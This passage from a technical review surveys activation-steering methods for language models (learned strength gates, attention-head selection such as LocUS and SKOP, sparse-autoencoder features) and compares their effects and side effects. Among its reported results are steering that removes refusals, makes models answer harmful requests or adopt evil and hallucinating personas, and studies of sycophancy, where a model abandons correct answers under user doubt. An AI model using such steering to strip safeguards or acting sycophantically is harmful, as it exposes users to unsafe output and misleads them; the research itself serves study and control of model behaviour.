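On Llama 3 8B, the method also had a larger effect than the other steering methods in a test of political slant. It ranked second at making answers to malicious prompts safe, behind steering with a sparse-autoencoder feature.

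The paper measures side effects only through refusals and uninformative answers to the TruthfulQA questions. On Llama 2 7B, Min-perp lowered the share of uninformative answers from 37% to 15%, whereas ITI raised it to 45%. This share matters because a model can score well on truth by declining to answer. The paper does not test fluency, general knowledge or refusals on unrelated prompts, so it is unclear whether steering with several directions has smaller side effects than steering with one.

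### Limiting the shift to the normal range

In-Distribution Steering, from Vogels and colleagues, keeps one direction per layer and computes the strength separately at each token. It records activations from prompts on which the model already shows the target behaviour, and compresses them to the few directions along which they vary most. It then measures how far a new activation lies from their average, counting distance in standard deviations along each direction (the Mahalanobis distance). The limit ε is the distance within which 95% of the recorded activations fall. For each activation h, the method uses the largest α that satisfies

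distance(h + αv) ≤ ε

If no α does, it uses the one that brings the activation closest to the recorded range.

In the two-axis example, with v = (3, −1), suppose the warm texts average (4, 2), with standard deviations of 2 for warmth and 1 for safety, and ε is 2. The rule allows α up to 2.11 for a neutral state at (1, 3), but only 1.11 for a warm one at (4, 2). A state at (10, 0) is outside the range, so it gets α = −0.89, which pulls it back. The rule prevents steering from accumulating, but like any gate it leaves the proportions of v unchanged.

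Vogels and colleagues tested six models of 1 to 9 billion parameters on seven tasks with single-token answers and three with open-ended answers. The baselines were CAA at strengths of 1 and 1.5, and MERA, which uses a probe to set the strength and does not steer some inputs. The effect below is the share of unwanted answers that steering corrected, and a negative value would mean a net loss of good answers. The figures are the paper's open-ended results, averaged over all six models.

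| Method | Effect | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| In-Distribution Steering | 0.55 | 4.7 |
| CAA, strength 1 | 0.32 | 4.3 |
| CAA, strength 1.5 | 0.27 | 4.6 |
| MERA | 0.18 | 7.7 |

In-Distribution Steering had the largest effect by far and avoided MERA's collapse into broken text, but these rows do not compare the methods at equal effect. Only the task of removing refusals comes close, with average effects of 0.86 for In-Distribution Steering and 0.84 for CAA at strength 1. Adapting the strength did not make the text more fluent on that task, where CAA had the lower perplexity on all six models, averaging 5.1 against 5.8.

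Perplexity was the only side effect measured, and the comparison includes no perplexity for the unsteered models. MMLU was again a target, and steering towards correct answers on it made the Qwen models less accurate, with a net loss of 28% of the correct answers on the 1.5B model and 49% on the 7B model. The range check can also miss steered activations that leave their normal range, because the compression keeps only 40% of the variation in the activations and changes along the discarded directions don't affect the computed distance.

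### Learning the strength from examples

Hsu, Beaglehole and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models*, train the rule that sets the strength. Their method, CLAS, keeps a fixed direction d at each layer and computes

h' = h + (w·h + b)d

CLAS trains only the list of numbers w and the constant b. With w = (−0.5, 0) and b = 2.5, for example, a neutral state at (1, 3) gets a strength of 2, a warm state at (4, 2) gets 0.5, and a state at (7, 1) gets −1. Unlike the gates between 0 and 1, this strength has no limits, and a negative value reverses the steering direction. Training adjusts w and b until the steered model assigns high probability to sample answers that show the behaviour. Ten samples per task were enough, and training on Llama-3.1-8B took about 3 minutes, compared with 65 minutes for a search over fixed strengths.

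The table gives average accuracy on eleven tasks with 50 test prompts each. The tasks include step-by-step mathematics, translation, style and refusal. The concept direction comes from a probe, and DSAS is the token gate described in the previous section.

| Direction | Strength | Llama-3.2-1B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept | Fixed | 51.3% | 65.1% | 73.8% | 74.4% |
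| Concept | DSAS | 49.0% | 67.7% | 75.4% | 76.6% |
| Concept | CLAS | 58.9% | 86.5% | 83.6% | 88.0% |
| Random | Fixed | 22.9% | 32.0% | 24.7% | 35.6% |
| Random | CLAS | 46.5% | 72.4% | 63.1% | 65.6% |

CLAS also beat two common fine-tuning methods, LoRA and ReFT, on every model except the smallest. Its advantage over fixed steering came mostly from the harder tasks, with gains of 34 points in mathematics and 22 in translation. For positive sentiment, ornate vocabulary and safety refusals, it ranged from 1.5 points better to almost 5 points worse, so an operator steering tone or refusal may gain nothing from it. Some of the improvement may come from setting each layer separately rather than from reading the input. Hsu and colleagues attribute DSAS's weaker results partly to its use of a single strength across layers.

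Hsu and colleagues did measure side effects. They steered models towards mathematics, towards refusing toxic requests or towards answering harmful ones, and tested them on all eleven tasks each time. CLAS avoided the severe losses that sometimes came with fine-tuning. For the two goals about refusal, it did about as much damage as fixed steering. CLAS was still better for answering harmful requests, where it had a larger effect (80% against 62%), but not for refusing toxic ones, where the effects were equal. Performance on everyday instructions hardly fell whatever the goal, but performance on narrow tasks could fall much more, so a broad test alone would have missed most of the damage.

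The most surprising result came from random directions, which rarely steered successfully at a fixed strength. With a learned strength, a random direction on Qwen2.5-7B outperformed the concept direction at fixed strength, by 72.4% to 65.1%. On six of the eleven tasks it was competitive even with the concept direction under CLAS. This is likely because the rule that sets the strength has many trained parameters. On Llama-3.1-8B, w and b together hold about 131,000, so training can adjust the steering strength at every layer and token until the later layers produce the sample answers. A successful learned gate is therefore weak evidence that its direction represents the behaviour.

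### Gates for several behaviours at once

In October 2026, Gurgurov and colleagues extended CLAS to combinations of attributes, such as answering in Polish and with humour. Each attribute has its own difference-of-means direction and its own w and b, and the method adds up the shifts. The researchers first train each gate alone, penalising strengths far from a constant known to work, because a gate can otherwise learn to do almost nothing. Gates trained only this way work poorly together, because each then receives activations that the others have already changed. The researchers therefore retrain the gates with all of them active.

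They tested nine models, nine languages and fourteen behaviours, giving 126 pairs of a language with a behaviour. The score, out of 100, is high only if the answer has both properties and remains relevant:

| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Constant strengths | 49.6 |
| Gates trained separately | 64.8 |
| Prompt asking for both | 72.4 |
| Gates trained together | 82.5 |

The comparison with prompting is somewhat uneven because most behaviour gates were trained on answers that a larger model had written and a judge had screened, while the prompt contained no examples.

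The average general-knowledge score across four benchmarks and two Llama models was 70.7% without steering, 41.6% with two constant-strength vectors and 63.9% with two jointly trained gates. The gates had a much larger steering effect and caused less than a quarter of the loss, although a loss of nearly 7 points is still considerable. The study covers safety behaviours such as refusal and toxicity only as steering targets, so it does not show whether steering towards Polish or humour weakens refusals.

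Joint training also makes the gates harder to interpret. On Llama-3.1-8B, two gates steered with the same sign at 71% of positions when trained separately and at 39% when trained together, and they steered more strongly when trained together. A gate named after a behaviour may therefore subtract that behaviour's direction at many positions to offset the other gate.

### When the gate supplies the meaning

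Yuan and Vlachos (2026) show in *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* how a gate can make a crude vector look precise. Their main model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, had to judge whether a premise implies or contradicts a statement. It correctly concluded that if Alice is a friend of Bob, Bob is a friend of Alice, but it also accepted that if Alice is married to Bob, she is married to herself. It missed all 4,957 contradictions in a test of 16,384 items.

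The researchers built a vector from the difference between successful and failed cases and added it at layer 13 of 16. A perfect gate applied it only to rules whose correct answer was "contradiction". Accuracy on those rules rose to 100%, and there were no side effects on the rest of the benchmark because the vector was not applied there. The perfect score is not much more informative, since the gate selected rules by their correct answer and a vector that always produced the word "contradiction" would have scored the same.

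Yuan and Vlachos then removed the gate and steered the model on 500 items from rules it already handled. Accuracy fell from 99.6% to 40.4% (from 498 correct answers to 202). If the vector had improved the model's grasp of contradiction, these answers should have stayed correct. Yuan and Vlachos report 298 injected errors, but two answers were wrong before steering, so the net increase is 296.

Two further tests support the view that the vector carried a label. Adding a constant to the output score of the word "contradiction" gave the same accuracy as the vector on three other reasoning benchmarks. Steering corrected every contradiction when applied only to the final label, but none when applied only to the written reasoning before it.

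The paper's claim that no strength avoids the damage has weaker support. According to the paper, strengths up to 0.5 are too weak and strengths of 1.0 or more override the model everywhere. But its table shows ungated accuracy of 100% at 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0, with a collapse only at 1.5, the strength used in the main test. An appendix describes the perfect scores as results on contradictions alone. If that is correct, the table doesn't measure damage to the other rules; otherwise, it contradicts the claim. The evidence therefore shows only that this vector acts as a label override at a strength of 1.5 in one small model. Qwen-3.5-9B could not be used to confirm the result because it was right on only 45% of the supposedly easy rules before steering.

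An unspecific vector can work if every input that should open the gate needs the same response. CAST's refusal vector makes a model refuse almost anything, which is acceptable because every prompt that the gate should catch calls for a refusal. A gate for questions about family relations would be different, because some of the statements in those questions follow from their premises and others contradict them. A vector that always pushes towards one label would then cause errors even if the gate worked perfectly, and false alarms would add more.

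An operator can test for this by forcing the gate open on related inputs that need a different answer. Yuan and Vlachos treat at least 95% accuracy in such a test as a sign of genuine repair, but a vector too weak to do anything would also pass, so the operator must also check that the vector has its intended effect at the same strength. For a trained gate like CLAS, the operator should also retrain it with a random direction. If the results barely change, most of the effect comes from the gate, and tests of the vector alone will not predict how the gate and vector together behave on new inputs.

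## Steering only selected attention heads

Some methods in the previous section already act on attention heads. IDEEA picks the heads where a probe works best, and the most successful version of SADI scales head outputs. Choosing heads can also reduce the side effects of an ordinary fixed vector. In the earlier two-head example, with contributions of (2.8, −0.2) and (0.2, −0.8), steering only the first head avoided most of the damage to safety. In a real model, the operator doesn't know these contributions in advance and needs a rule for finding the few heads worth steering, out of 1,024 in Llama-3.1-8B.

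### Ranking heads by probe accuracy

*REAL* (2025) sets out the procedure that most head-level methods share. The operator scores the heads, keeps a few, computes a steering vector for each one from that head's own activations, and adds these vectors while the model writes. If zᵢ is the output of head i, then

zᵢ' = zᵢ + αvᵢ for every selected head

and the other heads run as usual. *REAL* warns that steering the wrong heads can severely degrade the model, so most of the difficulty lies in the score.

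Ranking heads by probe accuracy goes back to Inference-Time Intervention (ITI), which Kenneth Li and colleagues introduced in 2023 to make a LLaMA model more truthful. According to *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026), ITI records every head's activations on questions with true and false answers, trains a linear probe on each head to distinguish them, and keeps the K heads with the most accurate probes. Sankaranarayanan, Zur and colleagues (2026), in *Surgical Activation Steering via Generative Causal Mediation*, add that the activations come from the last token of each question and answer, and that accuracy is measured on a held-out fifth of the examples. The vector for each chosen head is the difference between its mean activations on true and false answers. The ranking takes little compute because it requires only recorded activations and about a thousand small classifiers,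 without any steering.

Probe accuracy can identify heads that affect a model's behaviour when steered. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Steering the Cognitive Behaviors of Reasoning Models at Test-Time*, trained probes to recognise reasoning steps in which a model checks its work, backtracks or tries another approach, using keywords such as "Wait" and "Alternatively" to label the steps. In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, steering the 7% of heads with the most accurate probes changed how often such steps occurred. One solution that normally took 17 steps took 12 when steering suppressed these behaviours and 45 when it encouraged them, and the answer was right each time. Steering the bottom 7% hardly changed the number of steps, though a random set of heads would have been a harder test. The finished method, CREST, steers the top 10% of heads. In its best result, on a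 set of competition mathematics problems, it raised accuracy by 17.5% and cut the number of tokens by 37.6%.

### Why a head that detects a property need not produce it

Probe accuracy measures how reliably a head's output differs between two sets of examples. It doesn't measure how large the difference is, or whether later layers use it. Suppose head A outputs 0.1 on average for toxic text and 0 for other text, and varies by only 0.01 around each average. A probe on head A is almost never wrong. Head B outputs 3 for toxic text and 0 for other text, but varies by 2, so a probe on head B is right only about 77% of the time. ITI would choose head A, although head B contributes thirty times as much. (These numbers are invented.)

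Heads like A may be common, because every head reads from the residual stream. Once an early layer encodes there that a text is toxic, many later heads will carry some trace of it, whatever else they do. In all three models that Tallini and colleagues studied, probes could detect the property in many heads, but only a few heads wrote strongly towards words that express it.

Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, found a similar gap between different parts of the model. They asked Gemma-3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B factual questions, then had the user reply with a doubt such as "are you sure?", and counted how often a correct answer became a wrong one. On Gemma, probes for this behaviour reached 99.6% accuracy on the residual stream and 97.3% on the outputs of the MLPs, the parts of each layer that process every position separately. Steering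 with these probes' directions nevertheless achieved little:

| What the researchers changed | Correct answers lost, Gemma-3 | Correct answers lost, Llama 3.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40.7% | 51.7% |
| System prompt asking for truthfulness | 40.7% | 37.5% |
| MLP outputs | 43.9% | 44.4% |
| Residual stream | 41.2% | 44.2% |
| Attention heads, random direction | 45.1% | 42.7% |
| Attention heads, probe direction | 34.4% | 25.0% |

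On Llama, steering the heads in a random direction worked slightly better than steering the MLPs or the residual stream along probe directions, so the gains at those two sites may not come from the probes. On both models, steering the heads along the probe direction worked clearly better than steering them in a random one. It also kept the accuracy of first answers within about 2.5 points of the unsteered model, whereas steering four MLP layers of Llama lowered it from 51.8% to 41.5%. The benefit carried over unevenly to other questions. On Gemma, the share of lost answers fell from 52.0% to 44.4% on MMLU but only from 52.4% to 51.5% on ARC.

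The heads with the most accurate probes attended especially to the user's objection and the model's own apology. Genadi and colleagues suggest that steering these heads works because it interrupts the path through which the objection influences the new answer. The residual stream contains the same information, but mixed with other information.

They also compared their direction with ITI's truthful direction on Gemma. Steering towards truthfulness improved both the first and second answers but did not make the model less likely to give way. The two directions shared only about a third of their top 32 heads, so heads chosen for one behaviour may not suit another, even one that sounds closely related.

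### Heads that align with the steering vector

Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026), in *Steering at the Source*, score heads by how much they contribute. They first look for a layer after which the difference of means for a persona turns sharply and then keeps its direction. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct this is layer 20, and in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct it is layer 14. Within that layer, the score of a head is the dot product

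sᵢ = (contribution of head i) · (sum of the contributions of all heads in the layer)

In the two-head example, the sum is (3, −1). The first head scores 2.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 1 = 8.6, and the second scores 0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.4. A head scores high when it writes a lot in the direction of the vector, so this score corrects the weakness of probe accuracy.

However, a head's score also rises when it contributes to the vector's unwanted parts. If the second head had contributed (0.2, −3.8), the sum would be (3, −4) and the scores would be 9.2 and 15.8. The second head would then rank first, even though it mainly reduces safety.

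The same three heads, which Izawa and colleagues call Style Modulation Heads, had high scores for all six personas they tested, from evil to humorous. In Qwen, setting the highest-scoring heads to zero made the model much worse at playing a persona, while coherence and MMLU stayed stable. Zeroing random heads did not have this effect.

To compare places to steer, the researchers varied the steering strength and had GPT-4.1-mini score each answer for the trait and for coherence. They compared methods at equal coherence by averaging the highest trait score each could reach at every coherence level from 80 out of 100 upwards. For humour on Qwen, this average was 60.7 with the three heads, 28.9 with the layer's whole attention output and 17.8 with the residual stream after the MLP. Across six personas, each both strengthened and suppressed, steering the three heads worked best in 11 of 12 cases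 on Qwen and 9 of 12 on Llama.

The exceptions on Llama all involved strengthening a harmful persona. For hallucination, steering the residual stream just after the attention heads scored 56.3, while steering the three heads scored 38.5. The judge's definition of coherence includes the absence of hallucinations, so success at inducing them partly counts as a loss of coherence. For harmful personas, steering the residual stream also sometimes preserved MMLU scores and instruction-following better than steering the heads did. Izawa and colleagues take this to mean that harmful answers involve more than style and depend on a wider set of components.

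The same experiments suggest that MMLU and perplexity, two common measures of damage, may be unreliable. MMLU scores changed by no more than 0.5% on every persona except hallucination, even at strengths where the text had already become incoherent. Perplexity did not reliably predict the loss of coherence either.

### How LocUS selects heads and limits the vector

LocUS, from Tallini and colleagues, scores attention heads by how strongly their output pushes the model towards words that express the property. It also restricts what the operator adds at each chosen head.

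**Building a word dictionary.** LocUS compares how often each word occurs in examples with the property and in examples without it. Each word w gets the score

p(w) × log(p(w) / q(w))

where p is its frequency in the first set and q its frequency in the second. Suppose "idiot" makes up 0.4% of the words in toxic examples and 0.01% in the others. Its score is 0.004 × log 40, or about 0.015. If "people" makes up 0.6% and 0.5%, it scores only about 0.001. LocUS does the same in the other direction, drops very common words such as "the", and combines the 70 best words from each direction. The operator can also write or edit the list by hand, and for about a third of the toxicity runs the researchers removed words that were too general.

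**Scoring the heads.** For every token in its vocabulary, a model has a direction that it uses at the end to turn an activation into a score for that token. LocUS takes the directions of the dictionary words and tries to rebuild each head's output from at most 50 of them. It must use the same words for all examples, so the choice reflects what the head usually writes. The head's score is the share of its output that this reconstruction captures:

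score = 1 − (squared length of what is left over) / (squared length of the output)

If a head's output is (3, 4) and the only dictionary direction is (1, 0), the reconstruction is (3, 0), the remainder is (0, 4), and the score is 1 − 16/25 = 0.36.

In practice, scores are much lower. For film reviews on deepseek-7b, the top head scored 0.111, so nearly nine tenths of its output lay outside the dictionary. Its best-fitting words were "film", "movie", "shows", "story" and "series", which indicate a review's subject but not whether it is positive. The second head's words, such as "terrible", "great" and "wonderful", matched sentiment better. An automatically built dictionary can therefore bring in the same kind of unrelated content that contaminates a difference of means, but the operator can read the list and remove the unrelated words.

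LocUS keeps every head that scores more than two standard deviations above the model's average. In models with about a thousand heads, this selected between 32 and 49.

**Projecting inside each head.** For each selected head, LocUS computes a difference of means and projects it onto the directions of 20 dictionary words. These directions are in the residual stream, but a head's output has only 128 numbers. LocUS therefore first maps each direction back through the weights that connect the two. The projection keeps 20 of the 128 dimensions. In the two-head example, if the dictionary contained only words about warmth, the first head's vector would change from (2.8, −0.2) to (2.8, 0).

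LocUS lengthens the remaining vectors until their total length matches that of the vectors in whole-layer steering, so the few selected heads are steered much more strongly. The researchers tried a range of steering strengths and kept the one with the largest effect on validation data, provided that the MMLU score stayed at or above 99% of its original value and perplexity on Wikipedia at most doubled.

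### LocUS against whole-layer steering, ITI and Style Modulation Heads

The comparison covers three tasks: reducing toxic answers, turning film reviews from positive to negative, and reducing sycophancy under system prompts that encourage it. Lower scores are better on all three tasks, and the sycophancy score runs from 0 to 100. Whole-layer steering adds a difference of means at every layer.

| Model | Method | Toxic answers | Positive reviews | Sycophancy |
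|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | Unsteered | 23.7% | 63.0% | 66.5 |
| | Whole layers | 6.0% | 25.4% | 61.5 |
| | ITI | 10.2% | 44.4% | 58.5 |
| | Style Modulation Heads | 7.5% | 55.2% | 68.0 |
| | LocUS | 2.0% | 0.9% | 52.0 |
| deepseek-7b | Unsteered | 24.1% | 65.8% | 57.0 |
| | Whole layers | 4.2% | 36.5% | 41.5 |
| | ITI | 33.2% | 20.2% | 37.4 |
| | Style Modulation Heads | 1.6% | 45.0% | 53.4 |
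| | LocUS | 2.6% | 0.7% | 14.9 |
| Llama-8B | Unsteered | 13.2% | 67.5% | 80.9 |
| | Whole layers | 2.8% | 31.8% | 82.5 |
| | ITI | 14.5% | 18.5% | 82.1 |
| | Style Modulation Heads | 11.5% | 51.8% | 80.2 |
| | LocUS | 2.0% | 11.9% | 83.8 |

LocUS had a larger effect than whole-layer steering and ITI in eight of nine cases. ITI increased toxicity by 38% on deepseek and 10% on Llama, even though the researchers chose its strength to minimize toxicity on validation prompts. Tallini and colleagues attribute ITI's weaker results to the fact that it selects heads that detect the property instead of heads that write it. This explains a small effect better than an increase in toxicity, because steering heads that only detect toxicity should change little.

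No method reduced sycophancy on Llama by even one point. With whole-layer steering and every version of LocUS, the score stayed within a two-point range across all strengths. The difference-of-means direction itself seems to fail here, in which case choosing other heads cannot help. Genadi and colleagues did reduce sycophancy in a smaller Llama model, but they used directions from probes and a different measure, whether the model abandons a correct answer.

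LocUS made the models' output less fluent. On DeepSeek, its large effect on sycophancy came with a rise in perplexity from 10.7 to 20.4, just within the limit, while whole-layer steering reached only 11.4. On Mistral's film reviews, perplexity rose from 6.8 to 11.6 with LocUS and to 6.9 with whole-layer steering. Most of the table therefore compares methods that reduced fluency by different amounts. The clearest exception is Mistral's toxicity result, where both methods had a perplexity of 8.2 and LocUS left a third as many toxic answers as whole-layer steering.

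MMLU stayed within 0.6 points of the unsteered score in every LocUS run, but a stable MMLU score does not guarantee coherent text. In experiments by Izawa and colleagues, the text lost coherence while MMLU stayed stable. An operator who adopts LocUS should therefore also score the coherence of open-ended answers.

Two further tests suggest that the result does not depend on one dataset or model size. When Tallini and colleagues built everything from online comments written by people, LocUS still cut toxicity by 75% to 99%, against 60% to 89% for whole-layer steering. On deepseek-67B, LocUS selected about 3% of 6,080 heads and again had a larger effect than whole-layer steering on all three tasks, but with higher perplexity. The method can work only if the property affects word choice, so it suits toxicity better than, say, flawed reasoning in neutral language.

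### What selection and projection each contribute

Tallini and colleagues also tested the two parts of LocUS separately. These are the toxicity results, with MMLU accuracy after the slash:

| Version | Mistral-7B | deepseek-7b | Llama-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 23.7% / 62.0% | 24.1% / 51.4% | 13.2% / 68.1% |
| Whole layers | 6.0% / 61.4% | 4.2% / 51.2% | 2.8% / 68.0% |
| Selected heads, no projection | 0.3% / 61.2% | 3.6% / 51.1% | 1.6% / 67.4% |
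| All heads, with projection | 3.6% / 61.8% | 8.0% / 51.1% | 3.7% / 67.6% |
| Selected heads, with projection | 2.0% / 62.1% | 2.6% / 51.4% | 2.0% / 68.2% |

Most of the gain came from selecting heads. Steering only the selected heads beat whole-layer steering in all nine combinations of model and task, although the difference was negligible for Llama on sycophancy. Projecting at every head often did worse than whole-layer steering.

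The selection-only version is also the best test of the scoring rule, because it steered the same number of heads as ITI. It beat ITI in seven of nine cases, but its perplexity was usually higher, so some of its advantage may come from stronger steering.

Adding the projection to selected heads brought MMLU back to the unsteered level in the toxicity runs. Across all nine cases, the projection raised MMLU in six, but by at most 0.9 points. It strengthened the steering effect in five cases and weakened it in four. An operator who wants most of the benefit with less work can start with selection alone and add the projection if scores on knowledge tests drop.

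### Measuring what a head causes

Sankaranarayanan and colleagues choose heads by intervening on them. Their method, Generative Causal Mediation, begins with pairs of prompts such as "Talk in prose. What is time?" and "Talk in verse. What is time?", along with the model's answer to each. It runs the model on the prose prompt, replaces the output of a single head with the output that this head had on the verse prompt, and computes

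score = log P(verse answer) − log P(prose answer)

A head that raises this difference pushes the model towards verse. Suppose the two log probabilities are −120 and −80 without replacement, a difference of −40. If replacing one head's output changes them to −110 and −85, the difference rises to −25, so the head has a sizeable effect. Because the score covers the whole answer, it suits behaviours that can't be identified from a single word.

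Testing every head separately is slow, so the researchers also tried attribution patching, which estimates all the scores at once from how sensitive the difference is to each head's output. Their third version, the knockout, sets a head's output to zero. They compared these rankings with ITI and random selection on three models of 10 to 14 billion parameters, for inducing refusal, reducing sycophancy and writing verse. An answer counted as a success only if a judge model gave it top marks for the behaviour, relevance and fluency. The success rates below are averages over ten strengths and twelve shares of heads, from 1% to 100%:

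| How the heads were ranked | All steering methods | Difference of means only |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing head outputs | 40% | 51% |
| Attribution patching | 40% | 51% |
| Knockout | 26% | 41% |
| ITI probe accuracy | 34% | 37% |
| Random | 27% | 32% |

With a difference of means, choosing heads by probe accuracy worked only slightly better than chance, while choosing them by the causal scores worked much better. The fast approximation worked as well as the slow test, which makes the causal approach practical. There were exceptions, such as refusal on OLMo-13B, where ITI reached 58% and both causal scores reached 55%. ITI also did better on verse for Qwen and SOLAR with another steering method, which overwrites a head's output with an average.

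Averages over many settings favor a ranking that works at most strengths, but an operator will use only one setting. On Qwen-14B, steering every head at α = 1 succeeded on 94% of refusal prompts, 100% of sycophancy prompts and 94% of verse prompts, which matched or beat most settings that steered only some heads. But refusal success fell to 6% at α = 2, and success on all three tasks was 4% or lower by α = 5. When only the top 5% of heads were steered, refusal success was at least 70% at every α from 4 to 9. In this experiment, selecting heads mainly widened the range of usable strengths.

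The chosen heads did not always work on new data. With the best ranking for each model and task, success fell to between 10% and 30% on a different set of sycophancy prompts. The original sycophancy task may have been too easy, since steering a random 3% of heads could solve it completely.

### Heads that disturb attention

A head can also matter because steering it does damage. *Don't Lose Focus* (Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik, 2026) examines this damage for a method that steers inside the attention calculation. At each position, a head scores the tokens so far by comparing their keys with a query vector. Adding a steering vector r to the query changes the score of token j by an amount proportional to r·kⱼ, where kⱼ is that token's key. Attention would stay the same if every score changed equally, but in practice the changes differ, and attention can move away from tokens the model needs.

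In contexts of about 250 tokens, fewer than 30 tokens received 80% of a head's attention. Steering often shifted attention from these tokens to the others. When Llama-3.1-8B was steered towards power-seeking in one test, it wrote that the price of a pizza was missing, although the question gave it. It made this kind of mistake on 11 of 100 mathematics problems.

Preventing every change in attention would be too crude, because steering works by changing attention. When Luo and colleagues removed the directions behind just 20% of the variation in the keys, most of the steering effect disappeared. Their method, SKOP, removes only the parts of r that move attention from important tokens to unimportant ones. It does so at the heads with the highest risk score:

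risk = average of (r·(kₐ − k_b))² / ‖r‖²

Here a is an important token and b an unimportant one, taken from ordinary tasks such as mathematics and reading comprehension. SKOP still steers all heads, but uses the cleaned vector at the riskiest fifth. This makes it possible to compare leaving heads out with cleaning their vectors. All the steered rows use the same strength on Llama-3.1-8B, and general accuracy is the mean of a common-sense and a mathematics test:

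| Heads steered | Truthfulness | General accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.1 | 72.9 |
| All | 65.6 | 29.3 |
| Only the riskiest 20% | 54.5 | 43.8 |
| Only the other 80% | 58.2 | 56.6 |
| All, with shorter vectors at the riskiest 20% | 64.5 | 36.4 |
| All, with cleaned vectors at the riskiest 20% (SKOP) | 64.1 | 62.6 |

Leaving the riskiest heads unsteered recovered 27 points of general accuracy but lost more than a third of the gain in truthfulness. SKOP recovered 33 points and kept almost all of the gain. Merely shortening the vectors at the same heads helped far less, so the direction of what SKOP removes matters more than the amount. In a test on the riskiest heads alone, the part SKOP keeps produced 88% of their steering effect and 21% of their damage.

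The riskiest heads had a stronger steering effect than the heads that best separate the examples, but they also lowered general accuracy more. Head selection works worst when steering the same heads produces both the benefit and the harm, as it does here. An operator who selects heads only by their effect on the target could end up with the most harmful ones.

SKOP applies only to steering queries. Luo and colleagues also compare it with ITI and report heavy damage from ITI, but they applied ITI to every head, so their comparison does not test ITI's head selection.

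### Selecting heads separately for each prompt

The best heads to steer may change with the input. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (Zeng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) deals with conflicts between system and user instructions, such as "answer in English" and "answer in French". Its method, V-Steer, processes the prompt once and measures how much each instruction contributes, through each head, to the score of the first word the model would write. It selects the heads where the user's instruction contributes more than the system's. At those heads, it multiplies the stored values of the system instruction by 3.5 and those of the user's instruction by 0.25, instead of adding a vector.

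On Llama-3.1-8B, steering only the selected heads raised compliance with the system prompt from 6.8% to 83.5% in the simplest test. Steering every head instead improved compliance by another 0.4 to 1.4 points across four tests, but raised the share of answers that collapsed into repetition from 0.02% to 0.29%. Zeng and colleagues also tried random heads, the heads that V-Steer had rejected, and a ranking based on gradients. None had a lower collapse rate than the original selection. Collapse was rare even when every head was steered, affecting about three answers in a thousand, so selection reduced an already rare failure in exchange for slightly lower compliance.

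Steering only selected heads did not prevent other side effects. A simpler version that treats the entire system and user messages as the conflicting instructions lowered the MMLU score from 66.1% to 57.6%. Suppressing the user's message less strongly limited the loss to 1.9 points, with compliance at 60.6%. The standard version also lowered scores on two safety tests by 7.5 and 8.6 points when the two instructions agreed and no steering was needed.

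### How many heads a behaviour needs

Head selection assumes that a behaviour depends on few heads, but the methods differ widely in how many they use:

| Method | What the score measures | Share of heads steered |
|---|---|---|
| Style Modulation Heads | Alignment with the layer's steering vector | 0.3% on Llama-3.1-8B |
| LocUS | Output that dictionary words can reconstruct | 3% to 5% |
| CREST | Probe accuracy | 10% |
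| Generative Causal Mediation | Effect on the probability of the answer | 1% to 10%, though 100% also worked on some tasks |
| SKOP | Disturbance of attention | 100%, with cleaned vectors at 20% |

These shares are limited evidence of how many heads a behaviour depends on, because the methods partly determine them in advance. CREST fixes its share at 10%. LocUS keeps heads that score at least two standard deviations above the average. This rule can never select more than a fifth of the heads, and selects about 2.3% if the scores follow a normal distribution, so it would pick out a small group even for a behaviour that depended on every head.

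Removing or replacing heads gives better evidence. The zeroing test by Izawa and colleagues supports the assumption for personas in Qwen2.5-7B. However, in two larger models, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, they found Style Modulation Heads in several layers instead of one. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues succeeded by steering all heads, which is evidence against the assumption, at least for simple behaviours. They expect selection to matter more when an operator controls several behaviours at once, but did not test this.

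The number of heads to steer is a setting to tune, like the steering strength. An operator should compare the chosen heads with all heads and with several random sets of the same size, adjusting the strength in each case so that the steering effect is equal. If the random sets cause as few side effects as the chosen heads, ranking the heads did not help reduce side effects.

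## Steering selected features and neurons

Even a well-chosen attention head encodes several properties, so feature-level methods steer along directions that each ideally represent one property. GAPS (Fereidouni et al.) instead selects single coordinates of the activation.

### How a sparse autoencoder splits an activation

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that researchers train on activations recorded at one layer of a language model. Its encoder turns an activation h into a long list of feature values z, and its decoder rebuilds the activation from them:

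z = σ(Wh + c)

ĥ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + b

W, c and b are trained numbers, and each feature has its own direction d. The function σ sets most feature values to zero. In some SAEs it zeroes every value below a learned threshold, and in others it keeps only the k largest. Training rewards an accurate reconstruction that uses few features. *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues, 2024) uses an SAE with 24,576 features, of which at most 32 are active at any token.

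The features come without names, so researchers usually name them by reading the texts that activate them. The reconstruction is never exact, and the difference h − ĥ is called the reconstruction error.

### Adding a feature or changing it only where it is active

To steer with an SAE, the operator changes the value of one feature from z to z', decodes the edited list and usually adds the reconstruction error back. Everything except the edited feature then cancels out, so the activation changes by exactly (z' − z)d. The side effects depend on how the operator chooses z'. Suppose a feature is silent (z = 0) at one token and has the value 3 at another:

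| Operation | Change along d, silent token | Change along d, active token |
|---|---|---|
| Add 10d | +10 | +10 |
| Clamp the feature to 10 | +10 | +7 |
| Multiply the feature by 4 | 0 | +9 |
| Clamp the feature to 0 | 0 | −3 |

The first two operations steer every token, as a plain steering vector does. Multiplying the feature's activation or clamping it to zero changes nothing where the feature is inactive, so these two operations have a built-in gate and need no separate probe. However, the gate is only as accurate as the encoder.

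The built-in gate works best for removing a behaviour. It cannot introduce one, because multiplying an inactive refusal feature leaves it inactive. To limit refusals to dangerous prompts, an operator could use one feature to detect the danger and another to produce the refusal, which O'Brien and colleagues suggest as future work.

### A refusal feature that lowered exam scores

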